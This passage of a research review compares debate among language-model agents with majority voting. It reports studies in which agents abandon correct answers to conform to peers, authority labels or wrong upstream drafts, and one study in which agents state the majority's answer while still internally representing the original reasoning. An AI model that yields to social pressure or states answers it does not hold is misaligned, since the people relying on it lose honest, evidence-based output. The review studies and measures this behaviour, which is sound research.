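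Their experiment is still the best evidence against the view that voting is always enough. Voting accuracy stopped improving after about ten votes, while mixture-of-agents reached 71.4%. In this method, several agents answer, successive layers of agents write improved answers after reading the previous layer's, and a final agent combines the results. But with the smaller Llama model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that a mixture of agents scored 7.2 points below voting. A stronger model may be better at combining answers, although the two experiments also used different numbers of agents and layers.

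Ferreira and colleagues' transcripts show that debate can correct mistakes and still offer no advantage over voting. Helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one (7.6% against 4.0%). Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of their wrong initial majorities, and teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers. But a vote among nine independent answers reached the same accuracy without any exchange, and it probably starts with fewer wrong majorities than a vote among three. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because agents reread the transcript in every round.

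Long debate transcripts can distort results. In some of Ferreira and colleagues' debates, the transcripts grew too long for the model to process, and agents returned empty answers that counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate scored 1.8 points lower than voting, but almost the whole gap disappeared once the models had enough room to process the transcripts. Other experiments that found debate harmful may have the same flaw.

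Reading other agents' messages also uses tokens that an agent could spend on reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues assume that each agent has a fixed number of tokens, W, for both. In a group of n agents, each has about W − q − (n − 1)m tokens left to work out its answer after reading a question of q tokens and n − 1 messages of m tokens each. Across five models and four sets of questions, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. Voting's advantage was largest when tokens were scarce and almost disappeared when they were plentiful.

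In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared agents that debate with agents that reconsider alone, a comparison missing from several earlier experiments. With small models, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and was no more accurate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many gains and losses that cancelled out.

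Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies. Groups of communicating agents had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the group was compared with a vote instead. Six of the nine studies were sceptical from the start, so the proportion of leads that disappear may be lower in the literature as a whole.

Discussion can also make errors harder to detect. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five independent answers were unanimous and wrong on 2.4% of the questions. After debate, the five agents were unanimous and wrong on 16.4%, though accuracy was much the same. A person who relied on disagreement as a sign of trouble would have had no warning of the error on nearly seven times as many questions.

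Disagreement is useful only if someone acts on it, and a majority vote discards the minority answer. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three different models debated 1,754 questions and then voted. They were split two to one on 686 questions after the debate, and the dissenter was right in about a quarter of those splits. The vote scored 74.3% overall. Siding with the dissenter only when the dissenter was right would have raised the score to 84.3%, but always doing so would have lowered it, because the majority was right far more often.

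## Why agents change their answers

Discussion can outperform a vote only if agents change their answers for good reasons. A peer may persuade an agent by pointing out a finding it had overlooked, or the agent may switch out of conformity. In a transcript, both appear as one answer followed by another, and the agent's explanation may leave out the reason it switched.

### Asch's lines and the lone ally

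In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would deny what they could plainly see. A participant sat with seven to nine others, all secretly working for Asch, and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On some trials everyone else answered first and named the same wrong line. Participants went along with them on about 32% of those trials. When one of the others gave the right answer, the figure fell to about 5.5%. One dissenter barely changes the size of the majority, so size cannot have been the main pressure. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reviews these results before repeating the experiment with language models.

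In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people follow a group. One is normative influence, in which people want acceptance or fear rejection, and the other is informational influence, in which they treat other people's answers as evidence. Treating answers as evidence can be sensible if those people judged separately, so a switch to the majority answer does not by itself show conformity.

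In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues tried to isolate the social motive by asking models whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no right answer. Each model voted after the prompt gave it a private preference and stated that its peers preferred the other fruit. Four of six models followed their peers more often when the prompt said that everyone would see each agent's vote. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot, but it conformed much more once the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations. Llama-3.1-8B reacted to neither. Making the vote public adds no information about the fruit, so informational influence cannot explain the difference. But the preference was a single sentence in a prompt, and a model may treat the mention of a public vote as a hint about what the user wants.

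### Asch's experiment with language models

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, including a text version of the line test, science questions and logic puzzles. Seven scripted peers each gave an answer letter but no reason. The researchers included only questions the model had answered correctly alone, and counted a switch as conformity only if the model adopted the majority's wrong answer.

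Agents conformed in 13.3% of trials on average when all seven peers gave the same wrong answer. Having one peer give the right answer made no significant difference (14.1%). The table shows how the result changed as more peers gave the right answer.

| Peers giving the right answer | Small models (up to 4 billion parameters) | Medium (7 to 14 billion) | Large (27 billion or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
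| None | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| One | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Two | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| Three | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Four | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Large models conformed less with each added ally. Small and medium models conformed slightly more with one ally than with none, and their conformity fell substantially only when the two sides were almost equal in number. The medium group is better evidence for this pattern because the small group contains only two models, one of them far more conformist than any other in the study. No group showed the sharp drop in conformity that a single ally caused in Asch's participants.

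Some of this behaviour fits informational influence. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that other models also found hard, where its own answer deserved least trust. Soffer and colleagues also found that models conformed more to their own group, which is much harder to defend. They told a model that it belonged to Group Blue and labelled its peers Blue or Green. The colours had no bearing on accuracy, yet conformity was 16.4% when the wrong majority was Blue and 4.2% when it was Green. People showed a stronger version of this bias in a 1990 experiment, conforming 58% of the time with their own group and 8% with another.

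The labels also changed the effect of a peer who gave the right answer. Soffer and colleagues averaged results over labels based on colour, model family, and whether peers were AI or human. Conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group was 16.7%, and it rose to 21.4% when one peer from the other group gave the right answer.

In these trials the models had to answer without reasoning first. When Soffer and colleagues let them reason, conformity with a unanimous unlabelled majority halved to 6.7%, and most effects of group labels disappeared. The small models also began to yield gradually as the number of allies grew, which looks more like weighing evidence than counting how many agents agree.

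### A wrong message to an agent that has the evidence

Asch's scripted peers gave no arguments, and the models had no documents to check. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an exchange closer to ordinary use. An upstream agent drafted an answer and passed it to a second agent, the receiver, which also had the evidence it needed, such as the relevant passages or a description of a database. The receiver then gave the final answer. The tasks were database queries, reading comprehension and questions that require linking several facts.

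The researchers kept the evidence fixed and changed only the message. They replaced it with a neutral placeholder, showed it as written, or reversed its conclusion while keeping its citations and step-by-step format. They counted an item as answerable if the receiver got it right from the evidence alone in at least two of three attempts.

Across five question sets, the five receivers failed to correctly answer 297 of 2,667 answerable items (11.1%) when they saw the message. The share reached 32% in the worst combination of receiver and question set.

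These figures understate the danger of a wrong draft, because many of the 2,667 items came with a correct one. About 40% of all drafts were wrong, and in the cases Gong and colleagues could check, nine in ten losses followed a wrong draft. If both proportions held for all answerable items, agents shown a wrong draft lost roughly a quarter of the answers they would otherwise have gotten right.

In 77 of 82 audited switches (94%), the receiver copied the specific wrong answer in the message. A message that only distracted the receiver would have produced a wider variety of errors. Reversing the message's conclusion changed accuracy as expected in all 11 combinations tested, with corrupted conclusions lowering it and corrected ones raising it. Changing only the final answer and the sentence stating it had a significant effect in four of nine combinations. The conclusion can therefore change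 a receiver's answer even when the supporting argument stays the same, though the argument seems to strengthen the effect.

Gong and colleagues then tested other explanations. Another attempt alone was not enough to cause the losses. On the database queries, GPT-4o-mini lost 17 right answers with the message and two after the same number of attempts without it. Letting the receiver answer before it saw the message did not prevent the losses. Labeling the message as a teammate's work, labeling it as an unverified tool's output, or leaving it unlabeled made no clear difference. For two receivers, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 points on one question set. Other comparisons had too few cases to show whether the label mattered.

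Two annotators read 60 reasoning traces in which a receiver switched to a wrong answer. For almost every trace, they agreed that the receiver had cited relevant evidence before following the message, so the receivers had not simply overlooked their evidence. It is unclear from the traces whether the receivers gave the message too much weight or stopped using the evidence altogether.

Messages also helped receivers with items they could not answer alone. When evidence was available, the gains and losses nearly cancelled, with an average change of −0.6 points. On one question set, even wrong drafts from the stronger model kimi-k2.6 raised scores by 19.1 points on items the receiver could not solve alone, though they lowered scores by 22.8 points on the 18 items it could. In most of the cases that improved, the draft's reasoning contained the right answer, and the receiver used it despite the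 draft's wrong conclusion, as supporters of discussion hope agents will.

### When the source of an opinion matters

Findings on source labels differ for medical advice. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented 1,035 cases to seven models over several turns and asked for a diagnosis. Without adding any clinical findings, they then told the model that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a particular diagnosis, which was in fact wrong, and asked it to reconsider.

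Every model's final accuracy was lower after the clinicians' opinion than after the neighbours', by 4.6 to 38.2 points. Models trained for medicine were often the most vulnerable. MedGemma-27B changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 30.9% of all cases after hearing from clinicians, and in 1.2% after hearing from neighbours. In the clinician condition, 97.2% of the new errors matched the clinicians' suggestion.

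The two prompts differed in wording as well as source, so Fang and colleagues ran a control with GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source. Accuracy was 64.9% after the clinicians' advice and 71.8% after the neighbours'. This 6.9-point gap is about half the same model's 14-point gap in the main comparison. The source mattered, but differences in wording and in the earlier conversations probably contributed too.

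Some deference to clinicians is reasonable, because their opinions are better evidence than those of untrained neighbours. It is harder to say how much an opinion should count when the model already has the full case. Fang and colleagues tested this with panels of five clinicians who disagreed. In the control below, the conversation before the advice was identical. The figures show final accuracy.

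| Advice | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | Med42-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis only | 59.4% | 41.9% | 9.8% |
| Both diagnoses, no vote count | 82.9% | 49.9% | 66.1% |
| One of five supports the right one | 62.4% | 43.4% | 20.1% |
| Two of five | 74.4% | 46.9% | 45.0% |
| Three of five | 83.2% | 49.9% | 83.8% |
| Four of five | 90.0% | 55.7% | 91.6% |

Naming the right diagnosis beside the wrong one greatly improved accuracy, probably because a model can recognise an answer it would not produce unaided. Adding that only one clinician in five supported the right diagnosis removed most of this benefit, although the patient's findings were the same. Med42-8B's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 20.1%. Accuracy then rose with each extra vote for the right diagnosis, even when the majority still favoured the wrong one. The format of the votes also affected some models' accuracy. In another test where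 one clinician in five supported the right diagnosis, Qwen3.8-27B scored 46.0% when it read the votes in one summary and 63.8% when each clinician made a separate statement.

In debates between copies of one model, the important label is often the one that separates an agent's own answer from a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, extended their earlier counting model, in which an agent gives every answer it reads the same weight. In the new version, the agent adds w_own to the weight of its own previous answer and w_peer to the weight of its peer's. If the two disagree, the chance of adopting the peer's answer minus the chance of keeping its own is

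[(A_peer − A_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / S

where A_peer and A_own are the agent's weights on the two answers before the update, and S is its total weight afterwards. The first difference reflects what the agent already believed. The second depends only on whose answer it was.

Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on its own answer and 2 on its peer's, with no other answers in play. If it adds 1 to each, it keeps its own answer with probability 4/7, or 57%. If it adds 1 to its own answer and 3 to its peer's, it switches to the peer's answer with probability 5/9, or 56%, even though it initially favored its own.

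Choi and colleagues removed the second difference by deleting the labels, so that an agent could not tell which answer had been its own. They tested five models on four question sets. Labels had shifted agents towards their peers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The effect was largest for Qwen-32B on medical questions. With labels, when it disagreed with its peer, it adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, so the gap shrank from 60.8 to 2.4 percentage points.

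An agent choosing at random would also produce an even split, so the split does not show that the agent judged the arguments well. Switches between right and wrong answers are more informative. For Qwen-32B on the same questions, anonymity reduced switches from a right answer to a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, but switches in the opposite direction by only 14.9%, so much of the harmful switching had apparently depended on the label.

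### How the source can matter in one study and not in another

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different labels. "Experienced clinician" and "untrained neighbour" indicate much more about how reliable a message is than "teammate" and "unverified tool output" do. Removing the distinction between an agent's own answer and a peer's is a third kind of change. The effects are also closer in size than the headline results suggest. The controlled gap for GPT-5-mini was 6.9 points, not far above the 5-point difference that Gong and colleagues could rule out for two receivers.

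Hu and Qu (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They attribute most of the effect to the asserted answer, with the source increasing or reducing it. They let six small open-weight models answer, then inserted six lines into the prompt and asked again. The table shows how often the models changed a right answer to a wrong one.

| What the model read before answering again | Right answers lost |
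|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines naming an option that did not exist | 15.2% |
| A wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named peers in a conversational style | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the harm came from showing a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. Labelling the lines with anonymous persons slightly reduced the harm, while attributing them to the expert panel added 12.9 points. Placing the answer in a "retrieved reference" had about as much effect as the panel, which suggests that the models respond to signs of authority in general, not only to people. Repeating one line could also be more persuasive than adding speakers, although repetition adds no evidence.

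The exact percentages may not hold in other settings. Three of these models also appear in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, where seven wrong peers moved medium-sized models in only about 10% of trials. Hu and Qu tested models with at most 9 billion parameters and made them answer without reasoning. Their ranking of the conditions is more useful than the rates, and it implies that anonymity can remove the extra influence of a label but will leave much of the influence of the answer itself.

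### How many changes need peers at all

Agents also change their answers without reading anything new. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five GPT-4o agents and 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the agents had disagreed. Each agent reconsidered its first answer under three separate conditions, once alone, once after reading only its peers' answers, and once after reading their answers and reasoning. The researchers then sorted all 5,200 agent-question pairs.

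| What happened | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Stable alone, adopted a peer's answer after seeing answers only | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after reading reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other patterns | 143 | | | |
| Never changed | 1,687 | | | |

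When agents reconsidered their answers without seeing a peer's, they changed 37.0% of them. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same in that control, agents abandoned 29.3% for a peer's answer that came with no argument. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. That name overstates the evidence, because a peer's answer can remind an agent of an option it had dismissed too quickly. The 29.3% probably also includes some ordinary instability, since the control gave agents only one chance to reconsider and an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on a second try. Reading the peers' answers raised the total share of changed answers from 37.0% to 46.9%.

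The wording of the request also affects how often agents change their answers. In a separate test on difficult science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

Reading peers' reasoning made agents more likely to change their answers, but not noticeably better at telling good answers from bad. Hao and colleagues compared agents that started wrong but had a peer with the right answer with agents that started right, adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. When agents saw only their peers' answers, 33.1% of the wrong ones adopted a right answer and about 24.4% of the right ones adopted a wrong answer. When they also saw reasoning, the figures were 40.4% and 32.1%. Agents were therefore more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one, but reasoning increased both kinds of switch by similar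 amounts. After a majority vote, groups that had read one another's reasoning were exactly as accurate as groups whose members had reconsidered alone.

Models differ in which kinds of peer message make them change their answers. Hao and colleagues picked cases in which GPT-4o had been easy to mislead and had one peer give a fixed wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted it in 64.8% of cases when the peer only asserted that the answer was correct, in 78.2% when the peer added text that did nothing to solve the question, and in 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 23.8%, 11.8% and 37.2%. A false argument made both models more likely to switch than assertion alone, but the unhelpful text made GPT-4o more likely to switch and DeepSeek less likely, which suggests that DeepSeek's answers depended partly on the content of the text.

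### What a model represents after it yields

An agent's internal activity might show whether it has accepted an answer or only stated it. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) searched this activity for the "bridge", a fact that the model needs to reach its answer but that nobody in the conversation mentions. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model must first work out that the country is Spain. After the model answers "Madrid", three scripted peers insist on "Rome". If the model switches to "Rome", researchers can check whether its internal activity still represents Spain.

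Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into the words the model is close to producing. For agents that gave in, they measured how often the original bridge was among the top 100 candidate words or word fragments, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated bridge. A score of 0 means no detectable trace of the original bridge. They repeated the test after hiding the agent's own first answer from the transcript.

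| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Bridge score, visible | Bridge score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When their first answers were hidden, agents in all four models still represented the original bridge while stating the majority's answer. They must have worked it out again from the question, because the transcript no longer contained an answer they could recover it from. Members of a group can therefore state the same answer while still processing information that the answer doesn't reveal.

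This does not prove that the agents privately kept their old opinion. Ni and Zou stress that representing a fact differs from believing it, and a model may compute "Spain" automatically, whatever answer it then gives. To test whether the bridge still affected the answer, they strengthened it inside the model. In Qwen3.5-4B this restored the original answer in 41% of attempts, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated bridge. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B and absent in Gemma and Llama. A low score is just as hard to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state something else regardless of what they believed, three of the four models showed almost no trace of the original bridge, although nothing had persuaded them to change their minds.

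Whether an agent could see its first answer had a larger effect on its behaviour. In Ni and Zou's study, three models resisted their peers better when they could see it, whereas Gong and colleagues found that answering first gave no protection. This may be because the peers in Ni and Zou's study made bare statements, which an agent can compare with its own earlier statement, while the agents in Gong and colleagues' study read a draft with supporting reasoning. Llama gave in more often when its answer was visible, so even against bare statements the protection depends on the model.

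### How to separate persuasion from conformity

A decisive experiment would vary the argument, the number of independent opinions and the audience separately. Each agent would first answer alone several times and then reconsider alone, so that the researchers could set aside unstable answers. It would next read messages supporting another answer, and the researchers would change one feature at a time. Finally, they would delete the messages and ask a new question that depends on the same fact. Three explanations of a switch predict different results:

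| Change | Persuasion by evidence | Social conformity | Sensitivity to repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound argument replaces a flawed one of equal length | More switches | No difference | No difference |
| Three separate judgments replace one judgment that two peers copied | More switches | No difference | No difference |
| The group can see the revised answer | No difference | More switches | No difference |
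| The text stays but the speakers disappear | Little difference | Fewer switches | No difference |
| A related question follows without the messages | Agent applies the new fact | Agent returns to its old view | Agent returns to its old view |

Each of the studies above covers part of this design. Hao and colleagues varied the argument and included a control for reconsidering alone, Hu and Qu removed the speakers, and Bito and colleagues varied the audience. None combined these changes on the same questions or tested whether a switch carried over to a related question.

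The flaw in the bad argument should be one that the agent reliably finds when it checks the argument alone, with no sign that any peer accepts it. Otherwise an agent that weighed the argument and missed the flaw would look the same as one that never weighed it.

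## How far agents share the same errors

A sound argument can correct a group only if some member can make it. If every agent has misread the same finding or lacks the same fact, none can object, and discussion and voting will both produce the mistake. This risk depends on how strongly the agents' errors are correlated.

### The effective number of voters

Suppose that each of n agents is right with probability p. The share of agents that are right varies from question to question, and if they err independently its variance is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as the group grows. Now suppose that the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the two agents always fail together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance as

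[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The second bracket is the penalty for shared errors. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent agents whose answers would vary as much:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five agents whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent agents, and twenty are equivalent to about 1.9. As the group grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.5 a group of any size is equivalent to fewer than two independent agents.

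The formula assumes that all agents are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It also describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. As *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) points out, correlations between pairs do not determine the accuracy of a three-way vote. In both groups below, each agent is right 70% of the time and every pair's errors correlate at 0.5, so the effective number is 1.5.

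| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 49% | 31.5% | 0% | 19.5% | 80.5% |
| Group B | 59.5% | 0% | 31.5% | 9% | 59.5% |

Agents in group A err either alone or all together, and their majority vote is slightly more accurate than that of three independent agents (78.4%). In group B, errors are always shared by two or three agents, and the vote is less accurate than a single agent. A low effective number indicates that agreement is weak evidence, but the accuracy of a particular group's vote can only be measured on questions with known answers.

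### Measured correlations

Repeated runs of one model share more errors than different models do. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between answers from different models of similar accuracy. At these correlations, five runs of one model would be worth 1.2 independent voters, and five different models would be worth 1.9. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters it simulated, so extra runs could correct almost nothing.

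Several teams have measured correlations between models from different developers, each using a different task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked models whether one sentence follows from another. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) used multiple-choice questions, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used forecasts of real events.

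| Models | Source | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Seven models | Nee and colleagues | 0.285 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.2 |

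The forecasting figure probably exaggerates the problem. Two perfect forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will have identical errors whatever happens, because neither can foresee the outcome. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares its result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those correlations come from other research that used different questions.

In Kohli's study, the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items were those on which people disagreed most. Models that share a defensible minority reading therefore count as making the same error. Still, the panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and about 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

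Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low standard, since a good exam question includes a tempting wrong option that would attract people too. But a vote fails when many models choose the same wrong option, so the result matters whatever its cause.

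Models from different developers can also make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

### What the group could have known

Often at least one model in a group gives the right answer, but the group's vote selects a wrong one. At least one of Nee and colleagues' seven models was right on 99.8% of questions, but the most common answer was right on only 88.6%, compared with 95.3% for the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, while the vote scored 84.3% and the best model 90.5%. The paper concludes that the collective "knows" the answer and attributes the gap to correlated errors.

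That conclusion overstates the group's ability. On questions with four options, 15 agents guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. Chen tested the effect of the answer format by giving a large group of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without the options. At least one model answered each question correctly with the options, but without them there were ten questions that every model missed. An open diagnosis is closer to the test without options, because doctors do not receive a list of possible answers.

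A vote can only choose among the answers it receives, so it cannot get a question right if every member misses it. Chen found that all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs. Discussion does not have this limit, because agents can produce an answer that none of them started with, as some of Du and colleagues' groups did.

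A group's vote can be less accurate than its best member because weaker models outvote stronger ones, as well as because the models' errors are correlated. Chen tested every possible trio from 15 models. On average, the trio's vote scored 10 points below its best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one, mainly because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When the models were about equally accurate, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best model by about 2.7 points.

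### Whether stronger models err more alike

Most of the evidence suggests that agents do share the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after adjusting for developer. They cite a separate project by Goel and colleagues that reached the same conclusion. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the three frontier judges had an error correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for the small open-weight ones. Frontier judges from different companies had about the same correlation as judges from Google alone, so having the same developer alone doesn't explain the difference.

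The correlation among frontier models' errors hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, as measured by the open-weight judges' errors. This is evidence against the explanation that strong models fail only on the hardest questions, where everyone fails. But the adjustment may be incomplete, because the questions that are hard for small models may not be the ones that are hard for large models. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the correlation, since the best models would all appear to be wrong together.

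Two judges whose errors are more correlated can still make fewer mistakes in common if each is wrong less often. The frontier judges were wrong about 8% of the time and the open-weight judges about 34%. With the correlations above, two frontier judges would both be wrong on about 5% of items and two open-weight judges on about 16%. But frontier judges are worse at catching each other's errors, because when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the open-weight pair.

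*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is a possible counterexample. The two best models it tested, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while the weaker models' correlations averaged 0.90. But the paper measured how far responses departed from a standard, and the weaker models were all near the top of that scale, so the result is hard to compare with correlations between right and wrong answers.

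Adding weaker models makes a group's errors more varied, and in a study by Hossain and colleagues this helped when the weaker models were almost as accurate as the stronger ones. When they added five open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The combined panel's vote was right on 91.5% of one set of items, while a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right on 93.3%, with an effective number of only 1.4. On a second set, where the frontier models were only slightly more accurate, the combined panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

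### What similarity does to a debate

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, analysed what happens when similar agents read one another's answers. In their model, an agent first infers a "concept", an interpretation of what the question is about, and then answers according to it. After the agent has read n responses, the weight of each concept is proportional to

P(concept) × P(question | concept) × P(response 1 | concept) × … × P(response n | concept)

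Each wrong response multiplies the odds that an agent gives to the wrong concept. Suppose that the question and the agent's prior knowledge favour the right concept by 4 to 1, and that each wrong response is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. After two wrong responses, the agent considers the two concepts equally likely. After three it favours the wrong concept by 2 to 1, and after five by 8 to 1. This would be reasonable if the responses came from independent sources. If they come from copies of one model with the same misconception, the agent is counting one piece of evidence five times.

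Estornell and Liu prove three results from this model. As the number of identical agents grows, the chance that a round of debate changes their most likely concept falls to zero. As the number of similar responses grows, the concept behind them determines the next answer regardless of the question. As more agents share a misconception, the group's expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls.

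The first two results describe very large groups, so they do not show how a panel of three will behave. All three results assume that a response depends only on the inferred concept and the model, so they exclude the possibility that an agent checks a response against the question and rejects it. Supporters of discussion rely on agents being able to do this.

Their experiments with older models fit the general idea, because the more often an answer appeared among the 11 responses agents read, the more likely they were to repeat it. But when Estornell and Liu mixed models in standard debates, using three pairings on four tests, the mixed team scored below the better same-model team in all 12 cases. The models were too unequal for variety to make up the difference. On arithmetic, six GPT-3.5 agents scored 88%, six Mistral agents 19%, and a team with three of each 56%.

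Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, used a game called Fibonacci Nim to study debates between copies of one model. Players take turns removing objects from a pile, and nobody may take more than twice what the opponent just took. The best move can be calculated, so the right answer is known. The researchers sampled 20 answers to estimate how likely the model was to choose each move, then ran three rounds of debate. Whenever the model chose a move more than half the time before the debate, that move became more likely afterward, whether it was the best move or a losing one. An earlier version of the work, *When Debate Fails* (2025), calls this bias reinforcement.

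They describe it with a simple rule. If p₀ is the initial probability of a move and p its current probability, the next value is

p² + 2p(1 − p)p₀

The first term covers two agents that already agree on the move, and the second covers two that disagree. When they disagree, the move's chance of winning equals its initial probability, regardless of the arguments. A move that starts at 60% rises to 65%, 69% and then 74%, while the alternative falls from 40% to 26%. Oh and colleagues report that the rule fits their data with an average error of −2.5%, although positive and negative errors can cancel out in that average.

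The rule behaves much more like a vote than like Choi and colleagues' counting model, in which debate leaves the average belief unchanged. Its first step, from 60% to 64.8%, is exactly what a majority vote among three independent agents would produce, and the 74% it reaches after three rounds is close to the 73% from a vote among nine. Debate between copies may therefore make a common mistake no worse than a vote would, but it gives the minority no better chance.

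### Diagnostic teams from one vendor and from three

*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models developed by different companies make a better diagnostic team. Each team had three doctor agents and a supervisor. The doctors spoke in turn, read the whole conversation and gave a ranked list of diagnoses each time. The supervisor challenged them and ended the discussion when it judged that they agreed, or after 13 turns. All the doctors had the same instructions, so specialist roles could not account for any difference between them.

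In each same-vendor team, all three doctors ran on the same model, either o4-mini (from OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The mixed team had one of each. The supervisor was o4-mini in every main comparison. The test set included 498 cases from three parts of RareBench, a collection of rare disease cases, and 165 complex case reports published in 2024 from DiagnosisArena. The table shows how often the top-ranked diagnosis was right.

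| Arrangement | RareBench | DiagnosisArena |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 37.6% (Gemini) | 32.1% (o4-mini) |
| Best same-vendor team | 36.6% (Gemini) | 35.8% (o4-mini) |
| Mixed team | 39.3% | 36.4% |

The mixed team came first on both benchmarks, but its lead was small. On DiagnosisArena it diagnosed 60 cases correctly, against 59 for the o4-mini team and 53 for o4-mini alone. On RareBench, its lead over Gemini alone was 1.7 points, or about eight cases, but the published results for the three parts of RareBench add up to a lead of only about five. In the largest part, Gemini alone did slightly better than the mixed team. Chance could easily produce differences of this size.

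Two findings favour the mixed team. A second automatic grader, which matched diagnoses to standard disease names, gave much lower scores on RareBench but the same ranking (23.0% for the mixed team, 21.4% for Gemini alone and 20.2% for the Gemini team). The best single model also differed between the two collections, so a hospital using the mixed team would not have to risk choosing the wrong one in advance.

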